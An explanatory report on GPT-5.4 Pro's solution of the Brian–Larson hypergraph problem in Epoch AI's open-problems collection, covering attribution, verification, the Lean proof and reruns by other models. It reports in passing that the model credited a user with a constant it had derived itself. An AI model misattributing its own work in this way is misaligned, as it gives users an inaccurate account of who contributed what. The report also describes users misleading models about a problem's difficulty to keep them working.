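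Barreto and Price chose this wording from experience. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, they had noticed that GPT-5.2, an earlier OpenAI model, made little progress if they told it that nobody knew the answer. Barreto described their workaround as "gaslighting it into thinking the problem is easier than it actually is". When Epoch AI tried GPT-5.2 Pro and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on the collection before launch, the models sometimes recognised a problem as open and gave up. Barreto and Price's message doesn't call the hypergraph problem easy, but it does call it a test, which suggests that an answer exists. Neither their message nor Epoch's official prompt mentions that the problem is open.

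GPT-5.4 Pro answered the benchmark question in one reply, before the users had given any feedback. The reply contains the four-block construction, the proof for the factor 57/56 and the Python program.

In their second message, they asked how the new construction grows for large n. The model worked out that the construction's gain over k_n approaches 8.3%. It described 57/56 as a conservative guarantee but did not suggest a better construction.

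In the third message, the users linked to Brian and Larson's paper, mentioned the conjecture that a better constant was possible, and asked, "How far up can you push the constant?" They didn't give the conjectured value or suggest a method. GPT-5.4 Pro took the value from the paper, cited its corollaries for the two known bounds, and extended the construction from four blocks to any number, which was enough to prove the conjecture. In the same reply, it called the coefficient 13/24 "your" constant, although it had derived that coefficient itself one reply earlier.

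A later reply gives special hypergraphs for n from 15 to 25, which GPT-5.4 Pro found by a computer search over ways to combine smaller pieces. According to the model, it had exhaustively checked the ones for n = 15, 17 and 21, and larger hypergraphs might exist.

The users then asked for a self-contained report, detailed enough for a journal's reviewers, with a section on how to generate hypergraphs in practice. The model produced a PDF with its LaTeX source and accompanying code.

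### Who supplied each idea

| Element | Who supplied it |
|---|---|
| H(n), the recurrence for k_n and the upper bound | Brian and Larson |
| The goal of beating k_n by a constant factor from n = 15 | Brian, for Epoch's collection |
| Frames and the substitution lemma | GPT-5.4 Pro, first reply |
| The four-block construction | GPT-5.4 Pro, first reply |
| The conjecture that the leading coefficient is 1 | Brian and Larson |
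| The decision to aim for the best possible constant | Barreto and Price, third message |
| The harmonic weights for any number of blocks | GPT-5.4 Pro, third reply |
| The scope of the final report | Barreto and Price |

The harmonic weights are the hardest to attribute, because Brian and Larson's proof of the upper bound already uses them for a different purpose. The users linked to that proof just before the model generalised its construction, so the proof may have helped.

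But the link can't explain where the weights first came from, because the four-block gadget in the first reply already uses them, multiplied by 3. The model may have known the paper from its training data, but it still had to find the new use for the weights and prove that it worked.

Brian told Epoch AI that he had "previously wondered if the AI's approach might be possible", but that it seemed hard to work out. The model still gets credit for working it out, because none of the three messages before the results contains an idea of his. In Epoch AI's background document, written before the solution, Brian suggests looking for clever constructions of hypergraphs but doesn't describe frames or anything like them.

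Barreto and Price influenced the outcome by picking the problem and by continuing the conversation after the model had answered it. GPT-5.4 Pro had not proposed going beyond the 8.3% gain, so without their third message the conversation might have ended with the conjecture still open.

### Epoch's bar for "solved by AI"

On 11 August 2026, several months after announcing this solution, Epoch AI explained what it means by "solved by AI" in a changelog entry on its page for the collection. The core ideas must be "unambiguously contributed by AI". Epoch relies heavily on what a solution's authors report about their own work.

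The entry concerned the Mathieu group M23 problem, which asks for a polynomial whose roots have a particular kind of symmetry. Huang and colleagues had solved it with help from AI. One of them said the boundary between the human and AI reasoning was unclear, and another said people had made some of the most important decisions. Epoch therefore marked the problem as solved by humans. The next day it provisionally marked another problem, on Hadamard matrices of order 668, as solved by AI. An Anthropic researcher had credited that solution to three people and the company's model Claude.

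Brian's problem meets the standard more clearly than either of these. All the core ideas first appear in the model's replies. Brian refers to "the AI's approach". Reservoir's page for the Lean version attributes the informal proof to GPT-5.4 Pro and calls Barreto and Price its "prompters". Here readers can also check the attribution against the conversation.

Until 16 September 2026, Epoch used a stricter rule, marking a problem as solved by AI only if the AI had obtained the result "completely autonomously", and otherwise as solved by humans. It then added a "human + AI" label for problems where AI was instrumental but people directed it more actively over several rounds.

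The answer to the benchmark question satisfies even the stricter rule, since it took one prompt and one reply. The proof of the conjecture is less clear-cut, because people chose that goal partway through the conversation, but they did so with a single open-ended question, which falls well short of actively directing the work. In November 2026, Epoch's page still labeled the problem "Solved (AI)".

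### The Clever Hans objection

A commenter on Epoch AI's announcement wrote that two people, together with the mathematician who posed the problem, had merely found a sequence of prompts that made the model produce a solution, and called this "Clever Hans territory". Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. A psychologist showed that the horse was reacting to small, involuntary movements its questioners made as the taps reached the right number.

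That explanation depends on the questioners knowing the answer. Barreto and Price had no construction to reveal, and Brian had never managed to work one out. Cues also couldn't build up over the conversation, because the model completed its answer to the benchmark question before the users had reacted to anything. The reader was also wrong about Brian's role. In Epoch's account, Barreto and Price did the prompting and Brian confirmed the solution.

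A better version of the objection is that Barreto and Price could have tried dozens of prompts, or the same prompt dozens of times, and passed along only the conversation that worked. According to Quanta Magazine, Price usually asks a chatbot for a solution, gives that solution to a fresh instance to check, and repeats this until the result looks right. If he did this with Brian's problem, he did it outside the published conversation.

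If the solution was picked from many attempts, that would matter for judging the model's reliability, since a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts is much less useful than one that succeeds half the time. It wouldn't change who found the construction, because picking the best of many answers can't add an idea that none of them contains. Other models later solved the problem within four attempts in Epoch's own tests, so the result is less likely to have depended on Barreto and Price's wording or on a very large number of tries.

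### Tao's list of weaknesses

In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) warned that most evidence about AI's mathematical ability is not gathered under controlled conditions. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* divides his criticism into four weaknesses: reporting bias, undisclosed costs, unclear human guidance and possible contamination by earlier literature. It adds a fifth, the lack of systematic comparison between models, which Epoch's tests of other models partly address here. The published conversation removes most of the doubt about human guidance and some of the doubt about contamination, but it helps little with reporting bias or costs.

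Reporting bias arises because people announce successes and keep quiet about failures. GPT-5.4 Pro solved none of the open problems in Epoch's pre-release test, but Epoch's announcement doesn't include how many attempts Barreto, Price or other users made on this problem, or on the 13 others in the pilot. Failures were common in a similar setting. During the GPT-5.2 period, Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven compiled a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems. The Decoder reported that only 1–2% of these attempts succeeded, mostly on easier problems.

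We therefore can't infer from one solution how often GPT-5.4 Pro would solve an open problem of this kind. Some failures are also harder to find because Epoch AI stopped displaying failed AI attempts on its website on 27 June 2026, although an archived copy of the problem page still lists several.

It is also unknown how much computation the solution took, since neither Epoch's announcement nor its page for the problem gives a running time or token count. The Decoder's report on a different problem, one of Erdős's, offers a rough comparison. The same model took about 80 minutes to solve it and another 30 to write the solution up as a paper, though these figures leave out any failed attempts. Adamczewski and Bloom's own benchmark avoids this uncertainty by giving every model one attempt per problem and a budget of $300.

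Adamczewski and Bloom complain that the prompts behind announced results are often secret, so a mathematically skilled user may have steered the model without anyone knowing. The prompts that led to both results here are public. The strongest hint in them is that mathematicians expected a better constant to exist. This helps a solver choose which direction to work in, but the expectation was already in print in the 2019 paper.

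Contamination ranges from a model repeating a solution from its training data to a model combining known techniques in a new way, as human mathematicians do all the time. The first prompt's ban on internet searches can't rule out either, since a model doesn't need to search for something it learned in training.

On Christmas Day 2025, Barreto announced that a language model had solved Erdős problem 333. He and Price believed it was the first Erdős problem a model had solved entirely by itself. Within hours, another user of the Erdős problems website pointed out that Erdős had published a solution in 1977. Barreto admitted the mistake and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

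GPT-5.4 Pro's training data could have included Page's 2021 thesis and Brian and Larson's paper, but neither contains a construction that raises the leading coefficient. When Epoch AI launched the collection, it wrote that a solution would deserve a caveat if an existing result already contained most of it, but not if an AI system adapted known results in a new way. On present evidence, the hypergraph solution is a new adaptation.

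There may still be an earlier solution that nobody has noticed. Only about ten mathematicians knew the problem well, which means far fewer people could have spotted one than for a problem on the Erdős problems website. But Epoch AI's page for the problem mentions no earlier solution, even in the July 2026 note about removing the problem from the collection.

### Barreto, Price and Jaff

Barreto and Price, both in their early twenties, became friends in the summer of 2025 on a Discord server about AI. Price studied some mathematics at college but left before finishing. He told Quanta Magazine that he doesn't know enough mathematics to check the solutions he gets from language models, so Barreto helps him find mathematicians who can.

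Barreto had more mathematical experience. According to a profile in the Cambridge student newspaper Varsity, he took up Erdős problems in November 2025, after the start-up Harmonic partially solved one with its AI system Aristotle. By early December he had solved one without AI and made partial progress on another. He could probably have given GPT-5.4 Pro mathematical help, so the absence of any in the messages leading to the two results is more significant.

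In early January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro gave the pair a solution to Erdős problem 728, which concerns when certain numbers are divisible by others. Barreto used Aristotle to check the proof in Lean. This time nobody found an earlier solution, although Varsity notes that the arguments resembled previous work. According to Scientific American, an AI researcher gave the pair a ChatGPT Pro subscription each to encourage them.

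Varsity also reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Harmonic had all approached Barreto about jobs. By the time GPT-5.4 Pro solved Erdős problem 1196, in April 2026, he was saying that he would soon join OpenAI. In August, Quanta Magazine still described him as a Cambridge undergraduate, so it isn't clear whether he had started. His plan to join OpenAI gave him a reason to present its model favorably, which would matter for any claim he made about the number of failed attempts.

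Geby Jaff's solution is some evidence that the result did not depend on one lucky conversation. But Epoch AI's announcement doesn't name the model Jaff used or describe the prompts. It also doesn't mention whether Jaff had seen the first solution, which would make the second one weaker evidence.

### The offer of co-authorship

Barreto and Price, but not Jaff, were offered co-authorship with Brian. The two had a similar role in the work on Erdős problem 1196, which concerns sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Price got the solution to that problem from GPT-5.4 Pro with a single prompt, without knowing the problem's history. *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) develops that solution and has eight authors, including Price, Tao and the Stanford mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman. Its abstract describes the method as "suggested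 from output of GPT-5.4 Pro", but the model is not listed as an author.

In that case the mathematicians still had a lot of work to do. Lichtman told Scientific American that the raw proof was "quite poor" and that an expert had to work out what it meant. He and Tao shortened it, and the joint paper uses the method to prove several other results. For the hypergraph problem, the model's replies already contained the main arguments, and the model also wrote the first full report.

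Tao argues that solving a problem involves producing a correct proof and also having other mathematicians check it, understand it and make it part of their field. Authors can help by explaining the ideas in the proof and the false starts that came before them. Much of that work would fall to Brian, who confirmed the solution and planned the paper. Barreto and Price could still contribute mathematics to the paper. The published conversation shows no contribution from them to finding the proof, so for the work up to March 2026, co-authorship would recognise that they chose the problem and pursued the stronger result.

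## How the solution was checked

GPT-5.4 Pro produced a program and a proof. Epoch AI wrote a verifier to test the program's output for particular values of n. Confirming that the construction works for every n requires checking the proof. Brian, the expert on the problem, did this, and Math Inc., a start-up that develops AI tools for formal proofs, translated the proof into Lean so that a computer could check it as well.

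### Testing the program

The function returns a list of edges. A verifier has to check that the hypergraph has enough vertices and that no choice of edges uniquely covers more than n of them. Counting the vertices is easy, and the verifier doesn't need to look for isolated vertices because every vertex in the list belongs to an edge.

Checking the choices of edges is much slower because n edges give 2ⁿ choices, counting the empty one. The table shows how long a naive check would take at a million choices per second.

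| n | Choices of edges | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | less than a thousandth of a second |
| 15 | 32,768 | 0.03 seconds |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1 second |
| 30 | about 1.1 billion | 18 minutes |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 13 days |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 4 × 10¹⁶ years |

The problem's 10-minute limit applies to the solver's function, which has to produce hypergraphs for n up to 100. A naive verifier could not check them at that size.

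Epoch AI sells access to its verifiers and has not published the one for this problem, so outsiders don't know which values of n it tests or how it handles large ones. Epoch AI described a general method for problems about all n when it launched the collection. The verifier runs the submitted program on integers too large for the solver to have found the answers by search. Brian's problem suits this method because exhaustive search fails at sizes where checking an answer is still quick. Brian's background document gives bounds for n from 15 to 30, which is about the limit for a naive check, but doesn't list the values the verifier uses.

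For larger n, a verifier could test random choices of edges. A choice that uniquely covered more than n vertices would prove the hypergraph faulty, but the test could miss a rare bad choice. Integer programming software could search for the worst choice more cleverly, but it might not finish in a reasonable time.

GPT-5.4 Pro's hypergraphs are easy to check exactly if the checker knows how the recursion built them. Whether an outer vertex counts depends only on which blocks are idle, active or crowded, so four blocks have 3⁴ = 81 combinations. For each block we need two numbers, the size of its largest edge and the most vertices that two or more of its edges can uniquely cover. Checking the 81 combinations gives the same two numbers for the joined hypergraph, so we can repeat the process at the next level. The hypergraph for n = 100 takes at most 99 joins, which means checking about 8,000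 cases instead of the 10³⁰. A general verifier can't rely on this shortcut because other solvers may build their hypergraphs differently.

### Why testing cannot cover every n

Exact checks at every n up to 100 would not prove the claim. The problem asks for a constant c above 1, of unspecified value, that works for all n from 15 on. If a program's result exceeds k_n at every tested size, the smallest ratio of the result to k_n works as c for those sizes, but the ratio could still approach 1 at larger sizes.

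A program could beat k_n at every n from 15 to 100 without beating it by a constant factor as n grows. Suppose it uses GPT-5.4 Pro's four-block recurrence for n up to 31 and only the old method of joining two halves after that. At n = 64 its hypergraph has 260 vertices, which is 1.6% more than k_64 = 256. At n = 1,048,576 the gain is only 0.6%, and it shrinks toward zero as n grows, so no constant above 1 works. A program could also store a separate hypergraph for each tested n and contain no general method.

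Epoch AI acknowledges this limitation in *About FrontierMath*, which says that a verifier may provide strong numerical evidence short of proof, and that a solution counts towards the published total only after a mathematician has confirmed it. Epoch AI's page for the problem says that Brian confirmed Barreto and Price's solution but gives no verifier result, so it isn't clear whether the verifier played any part in the original decision.

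There is no sign that the verifier was faulty. Epoch AI removed Brian's problem for lack of notability, and cited an unreliable verifier only for the two other problems it removed at the same time.

### What Brian confirmed

Brian was well placed to judge the proof because he had co-authored both earlier bounds. He had considered an approach like the model's, and after seeing the solution he told Epoch AI, "Now I see that it works out perfectly."

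Epoch AI said that he confirmed "this solution", which could mean the answer to the benchmark question, the proof of the conjecture or both. His comments show that he accepted both, because he praised the matching lower and upper bounds, and the bounds match only with the general construction from the third reply.

Neither Brian nor Epoch AI has said how he checked the solution, including whether he worked from the transcript or the PDF report at the end of it, and whether he ran the program. Epoch AI doesn't name a second mathematician who read the proof.

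These details matter a little because the transcript leaves some routine work to the reader, such as checking the leftover gadgets and handling the rounding in the general construction. "Confirmed" could mean that an expert filled these gaps, or that an expert saw that the method works and left them unfilled.

The solution proved Brian's own conjecture and gave him a paper to write, so he had reasons to welcome it. This is only a weak reason for doubt, because the substitution lemma and the counting argument are short and use only elementary combinatorics. Any mathematician could check them in an afternoon.

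Brian could also judge whether the solution answered the question he had meant to ask. Epoch AI warned at launch that a verifier might accept an answer that lacked the conceptual advance the contributor was looking for. Brian wanted a better construction of hypergraphs, and he recognised one here. Because he knew the field, he was also one of the few people likely to notice if someone had found the construction before, which neither a verifier nor a formal proof can establish.

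### The Lean proof

Lean accepts a theorem only if its kernel, a small program, can check every step of the proof. Math Inc.'s Lean version of the argument has about 6,300 lines. According to Reservoir, the public index of Lean packages, the four main files contain the definitions of H(n) and k_n, the substitution lemma, the bound for all n ≥ 15, and the construction with any number of blocks.

The main result for the benchmark question is

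H(n) ≥ (26/25) × k_n for all n ≥ 15.

This is a gain of 4%, compared with just under 2% for the 57/56 in GPT-5.4 Pro's first reply. Math Inc. worked from the paper the model wrote afterwards, which uses better hypergraphs for small n. Since 26/25 is larger than 57/56, the Lean theorem also implies the original bound on H(n), but it doesn't verify that the program in the first reply achieves that bound.

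The larger constant already improves the bound at n = 15, where k_n is 43 and 26/25 of 43 is 44.72. Since H(15) is a whole number, it must be at least 45, one more than the bound in the first reply. Brian had used this case to show that brute force was hopeless. At n = 16 the theorem guarantees 50 vertices, two more than either the tree or Page's construction gives.

The Lean version also proves the general lower bound for every fixed number of blocks. This covers everything the model contributed to the proof of the conjecture, including the rounding it left out of its third reply.

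A Lean file can appear to contain a complete proof when it doesn't. It may assume a result as a new axiom, for example, or use the placeholder "sorry" where a proof should be. Adamczewski and Bloom, who built a benchmark on Lean proofs, used a checking program that rejects both, allows only Lean's three standard axioms and runs the finished proof through the kernel again. Reservoir's pages don't mention an audit of this kind for the hypergraph proof. Reservoir also has no build data for the package and refers readers to the repository's own automated tests. However, anyone with Lean installed can repeat the build and list the axioms behind each theorem.

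Lean also cannot check whether the formal definition of H(n) matches the one in the 2019 paper. If the formal definition had allowed isolated vertices, for example, arbitrarily large hypergraphs would have qualified and any lower bound would have been trivially true. People have to make this comparison, but they need to read only the definitions and theorem statements, because the kernel checks the thousands of lines of proof.

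The package includes a Python program that constructs the hypergraphs, but the Lean theorems are about the hypergraphs themselves, so a programming mistake, such as a wrongly numbered edge, would not affect the proof. Running the program for a few values of n and checking the output would probably reveal such a mistake.

### The upper bound outside Lean

Math Inc. did not formalise the upper bound, H(n) ≤ n × h_n. Reservoir cites Brian and Larson's paper for it. The conclusion that H(n)/(n ln n) approaches 1 therefore combines a computer-checked lower bound with an upper bound that people proved and checked.

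GPT-5.4 Pro's hypergraphs and its answer to the benchmark question don't depend on the upper bound. If that bound were wrong, H(n) would still grow at least as fast as n ln n, but we would no longer know that it grows no faster. An error is unlikely, since Brian and Larson's proof is a short averaging argument that the *European Journal of Combinatorics* published in 2021. The proof needs only finite sums and binomial coefficients, so adding it to the Lean version would be a natural next step.

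### Still one vertex short of 66

At n = 20, the Lean version gives 65 vertices, which is one more than Page's record and one fewer than the single challenge requires. We now know that H(20) lies between 65 and 71.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a hypergraph with 66 vertices. Checking one would take about a second.

Few people or models may have looked for a solution to the single challenge. The archived copy of Epoch AI's problem page lists only one attempt at it, a failed one by GPT-5.2 Pro. That copy lists GPT-5.4 Pro only for the full problem, and the current page no longer includes the single challenge. In the transcript, GPT-5.4 Pro's search at this size covers only hypergraphs that it could build from smaller pieces.

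### The planned journal paper

The paper that Brian planned to write does not appear to have come out by early December 2026, in a journal or as a preprint. In late November, Epoch AI described publication as still to come.

GPT-5.4 Pro's paper containing the proof, *A constant-factor lower bound for H(n)*, is in a public online folder. According to Reservoir, Math Inc.'s repository contains another paper and a "blueprint", a readable outline of the proof that guides people writing the Lean code. There is no public record of a journal's reviewers assessing any of these documents.

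A delay of less than a year is normal in mathematics and is not a sign that Brian has found a mistake. His paper with Larson was a preprint in 2019 and appeared in a journal in 2021. Developing further results from the model's ideas would also take longer than writing up the existing proof. Before the problem was solved, Brian predicted that a standard specialty journal would publish a solution. Because the lower bound is already in Lean, reviewers could concentrate on how the construction relates to earlier work and whether the paper explains it well.

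## Results of other models on the same problem

Before launching the collection in January 2026, Epoch AI tested two models on the hypergraph problem, and both failed. According to an archived copy of Epoch AI's problem page, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro failed all three versions, including the warm-up, which has a known solution. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think failed the full problem, and the page lists no attempts by it at the other two.

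GPT-5.2 Pro was a strong model at the time. It scored 31% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems on which the previous record was 19% (Epoch AI, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*). But for these first tests on the open problems, Epoch AI just typed simple prompts into the models' web apps, and it doesn't say how many times it tried each problem. It found that the models could generally solve the warm-ups, so GPT-5.2 Pro's failure on this problem's warm-up was an exception. On the open problems, the models sometimes kept using numerical optimisation when a conceptual approach was probably necessary.

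GPT-5.2 Pro's failure on the warm-up is weaker evidence against the model than it seems, because the warm-up is in one respect harder than the full problem. The warm-up requires 64 vertices at n = 20, but the program in GPT-5.4 Pro's first reply produces only 62, even though it solves the full problem.

### The test before GPT-5.4 Pro's release

Epoch AI had access to GPT-5.4 Pro before its release on 5 March and tested it on the open problems. The model solved none of them, but it made some new observations about one. That problem's author had expected observations of that kind and thought them relatively uninteresting. Epoch doesn't name the problem or list the ones it tried in its post.

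The post reads as if Epoch AI ran the whole collection, which held about 15 problems according to the changelog. However, there is no public record of GPT-5.4 Pro failing on Brian's problem. The model's only entry on the archived page is marked "Solved". Epoch may still have included the problem in the test, because the table is incomplete and omits three models whose failures the page describes in its text. Epoch may also have replaced an earlier failure with the later success. The current page doesn't show whether this happened, since Epoch stopped displaying failed attempts in June.

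### Six models, four attempts each

After Barreto and Price got their solution, Epoch AI finished a general scaffold for FrontierMath: Open Problems. A scaffold is software that gives a model tools, a token limit and a fixed number of attempts. Epoch AI used it to run six models on the problem, four times each.

| Model | Developer | Released | Solved | Lowest plausible success rate | Highest plausible success rate |
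|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | February 2026 | 2 of 4 | 10% | 90% |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | OpenAI | March 2026 | 2 of 4 | 10% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | Anthropic | February 2026 | 1 of 4 | 1% | 75% |
| GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | OpenAI | December 2025 | 0 of 4 | 0% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (max) | Anthropic | November 2025 | 0 of 4 | 0% | 53% |
| Kimi K2.5 Thinking | Moonshot AI | January 2026 | 0 of 4 | 0% | 53% |

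The "xhigh" and "max" settings let a model reason at length before it answers. The last two columns give statistical limits calculated from the four attempts, each at 95% confidence.

GPT-5.4 in this table is the ordinary version, so solving the problem didn't require Pro's extra computation. Epoch hasn't reported any runs of Pro in the scaffold, so there is no measured success rate for the model that solved the problem first.

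When Epoch AI expanded the collection in July 2026, the scaffold gave models a Python tool, a command line and web search, and each attempt could produce up to a million tokens of output. The scaffold used in March may have been different.

GPT-5.2 is the most useful control for the early failures. GPT-5.2 Pro had failed in a web app, possibly because it lacked time or tools. In the scaffold, ordinary GPT-5.2 had the same tools as GPT-5.4 and still failed four times. Epoch didn't report a scaffold run of GPT-5.2 Pro, possibly because that model had run into timeouts in Epoch's scaffold on Tier 4.

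### What counted as solving it

Epoch tested only these models' programs and did not check whether the models could then write a self-contained proof of the general result. GPT-5.4 Pro's first reply contained both a program and a proof, so the reruns reproduced only part of it. This matters because a program can beat k_n at every tested size without containing a general method.

The reruns are also no evidence that the other models could have proved the Brian–Larson conjecture, since Epoch doesn't report asking them how much the constant could be improved.

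### How much four attempts can reveal

A single success shows that a model can solve the problem, provided the verifier was right to accept its program. Repeated failure is much less informative. A model with true success rate p fails four times in a row with probability (1 − p)⁴. This is about 6% for p = 0.5, so four failures are compatible with a model that solves the problem about half the time. The 53% in the table is the success rate at which this probability drops to 5%.

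Models often have low success rates on the hardest problems they can solve. Epoch ran GPT-5.4 (xhigh) ten extra times on Tier 4, and it solved a problem that no model had solved before in just one of those runs. If its true success rate on that problem was 10%, there was about a two-thirds chance that four attempts would all fail.

The table can't rank the models reliably. If Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 both had a true success rate of 3 in 8 (their combined score), their scores after four attempts each would still differ about 70% of the time. Even the difference between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 could easily be chance. If the two were equally good and two of their eight combined attempts succeeded, both successes would belong to the same model 43% of the time.

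Grouping the models by release date gives a clearer result. Models released in February or March 2026 solved the problem in 5 of 12 attempts, while earlier models solved it in none of 12. If release date made no difference, the chance of all five successes falling in the newer group would be less than 2%.

A weakness of this comparison is that the two groups contain models from different developers, and only OpenAI and Anthropic have a model in both. Their newer models succeeded in 3 of 8 attempts and their older ones in 0 of 8. Chance alone would produce a split at least this favourable to the newer models 10% of the time. Google's models can't be compared in the scaffold because Gemini 3 Pro was no longer available, and the test included no newer version of Moonshot AI's Kimi.

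Epoch ran the older models to find out which was the first that could solve the problem. Of the six, the earliest to be released that succeeded was Claude Opus 4.6, which came out about a month before GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 Pro was therefore the first model known to have solved the problem, but probably not the first that could have. An even earlier model may have been able to, since the results are consistent with success rates of up to 53% for GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5, and nobody can now test Gemini 3 Pro.

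### Successes at three companies

Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all solved the problem, which is stronger evidence than any individual score because it makes explanations specific to OpenAI less likely. For instance, as of July 2026 OpenAI was the only organisation that had bought access to Epoch's verifiers, and someone might suspect that it had used them to prepare its model for these problems. That would not explain why Google's and Anthropic's models succeeded. Epoch also ran these tests itself, so the results don't depend on what Barreto and Price reported about their own attempts.

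The three companies' results are not fully independent, because their models tend to have similar abilities. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* combined many runs on the older FrontierMath problems and sorted the runs into six groups. Of the 290 problems, 165 were solved in at least one run, and 140 of those were solved by at least two groups. Epoch concluded that if one model can solve a problem, another probably can too, even one from a different company. The evidence for this is weaker than it seems, because three of the six groups contained only OpenAI models.

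If Epoch's conclusion is right, we should expect other companies' models to be able to solve Brian's problem once one model has. The reruns would then mainly be evidence that the leading models became able to solve it in early 2026, not that three companies found separate ways to build models that could. Comparing the constructions in the published solutions would better test whether they did.

### Could the solution have leaked?

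All the reruns took place after GPT-5.4 Pro had solved the problem, so the other models might have learned its answer in training or found it on the internet during the test.

The three successful models are unlikely to have learned the solution in training. All were available by 5 March 2026, before the solution came, and developers finish collecting most of a model's training data well before release.

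Web search is harder to rule out. Epoch AI's announcement of the solution includes all three models' successes, so those runs came before the announcement directed readers to the transcript. But Reservoir lists the Lean version's release date as 13 March, and Epoch hasn't given dates for the reruns. If the scaffold had web search during the reruns and the Lean files were already public, a model could have found a complete proof. Jaff, Barreto or Price might also have posted something online.

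The results count against this explanation. A model that found the proof would only have had to turn it into a program, and the Lean package even includes one. We would expect the newer models to succeed nearly every time, but they failed in 7 of 12 attempts. The older models used the same scaffold and never succeeded. The announcement doesn't mention them, so Epoch may have run them later, when the solution was easier to find. However, the older models may be worse at searching, or may not have looked for a solution at all.

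Epoch published the other models' solutions on the problem page. Anyone with the full logs can check whether a model searched the web and what it found, but Epoch hasn't reported doing so.

Similar constructions alone would not prove copying. Anyone who joins four equal blocks and tries to use the whole budget arrives at the same proportions as GPT-5.4 Pro, because the equations have only one solution. A shared unusual choice with no mathematical reason, such as the same arrangement of leftover vertices, would be more suspicious.

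A model that started from Brian and Larson's paper or Page's thesis would still have had to work out the improvement itself, so finding either one would not have been a leak.

Epoch AI's later benchmark of Erdős problems has stronger safeguards. Adamczewski and Bloom give models an offline collection of about 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022, but no network access during an attempt. Epoch also compares the models' knowledge cutoffs with the dates of any solutions. As of 29 October 2026, the latest cutoff among the models it had tested was June 2026, before anyone had solved any of the problems.

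A comparison of that kind works for Brian's problem only with models whose training data ends before March 2026. Models trained on later data may have seen the transcript, the Lean files or discussions of them, and cutting off their internet access would not remove what they had learned.

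## How the FrontierMath open-problems collection works

Epoch AI retires a problem from FrontierMath: Open Problems once someone has solved it, because published solutions can leak to later models. It therefore records which problems AI systems have solved and how much each one mattered, rather than giving models a percentage score. If a problem asks for a new record, such as a larger example than anyone has found, the first improvement counts as the solution. Epoch AI may keep testing models against the new record outside the benchmark.

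### Constructing book graphs

One of the original problems, which Epoch AI rates "moderately interesting", concerns book graphs. The book graph B_n consists of n triangles that all share one edge. It has n + 2 vertices, not n as stated in Epoch's short description. The task in Epoch AI's *Book Ramsey Numbers* is to write a program that takes n and outputs a graph on 4n − 2 vertices that does not contain B_{n−1} and whose complement does not contain B_n. The complement has the same vertices and joins the pairs that the graph leaves unjoined.

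For n = 2 we need six vertices. B_1 is a single triangle, and B_2 is two triangles with a common edge. We split the vertices into two groups of three and join each vertex to all three in the other group. Any three vertices include two from the same group, which are not joined, so there is no triangle. The complement is two separate triangles, so it doesn't contain B_2.

Rousseau and Sheehan proved in 1978 that no graph on 4n − 1 vertices can have both properties, as Epoch AI's *Ramsey numbers for book graphs* explains. They gave no constructions to show that 4n − 2 vertices are always possible.

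The answer is easy to check. For every joined pair of vertices, the verifier can count the vertices joined to both, and the count must be at most n − 2. For every unjoined pair, it can count the vertices joined to neither, and the count must be at most n − 1. At n = 100, the graph has 398 vertices and 79,003 pairs, which a laptop can check in seconds.

Before AI systems tried the problem, mathematicians had constructions for every n up to 21 and for an infinite family of larger values. In May 2026 David Turturean, working with GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, added two more infinite families and filled in all the remaining values up to 56. Liam Price got a graph for n = 70 from GPT-5.6 Sol Pro in July. The developers of an AI system called Station reported another infinite family in August. Epoch AI still lists the problem as unsolved, because none of these results covers every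 n. It stopped adding partial results to the page on 22 September.

### The Hadamard matrix of order 668

Other problems ask for a single object. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of plus and minus ones in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. Here is one of order 4:

```
+ + + +
+ − + −
+ + − −
+ − − +
```

A conjecture from 1893 holds that such a matrix exists for every order divisible by 4. From 2005, the smallest order with no known example was 668. Epoch added this case to the collection on 24 February 2026.

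A program can check a proposed matrix almost instantly by confirming that each of its 222,778 pairs of rows agrees in 334 positions. But there are 2^446,224 ways to fill the matrix, too many to search blindly.

In August, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted a matrix of order 668 and credited two colleagues and the company's model Claude. The mathematician Nechita, writing about the result that month, guessed that the method combined new ideas, a very strong model, a lot of computing power and software that kept improving a near-solution until it was exact.

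If that guess is right, the computing power matters for interpreting the result. When Epoch AI launched the pilot, it listed circumstances in which a solution would deserve a caveat. In one, an AI system suggests a search method and a company runs it on a supercomputer for a month, which might take less mathematical insight than the problem was meant to require. Separately, Epoch's decision to mark the matrix as solved by AI is provisional. Epoch will revise the label if the team reports that people contributed significantly to the main mathematical ideas, though the matrix would still be correct.

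### From 14 problems to 50

Epoch AI added two problems to the pilot's original 14 in February 2026. On 5 March it removed one problem because no solution to it would be publishable in its own right. According to Epoch, an AI system had generated a solution to that problem, and people had then developed the solution further. Epoch therefore excludes this earlier case when it describes GPT-5.4 Pro's result as the first AI solution in the collection.

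Epoch launched the full collection on 31 July, when it expanded the collection to 50 problems and removed three, including Brian's. Working mathematicians propose the problems, usually from their own research, and in the pilot they also rated how important a solution would be. For the expansion, an editorial board reviewed the proposals. Its members are Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, Dan Romik of the University of California, Davis, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester, who runs the Erdős problems website.

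Epoch AI sorts the problems into four notability tiers.

| Tier | Epoch's criterion | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | Posed at least ten years ago, with at least two independent teams having worked on it; connected to broader questions but not a priority for any large research programme | Book graphs |
| Solid result | A strong researcher in the area would be happy for their typical work to address such problems, but few people outside the subfield would pay much attention | A description of the symmetries of the 2-adic numbers |
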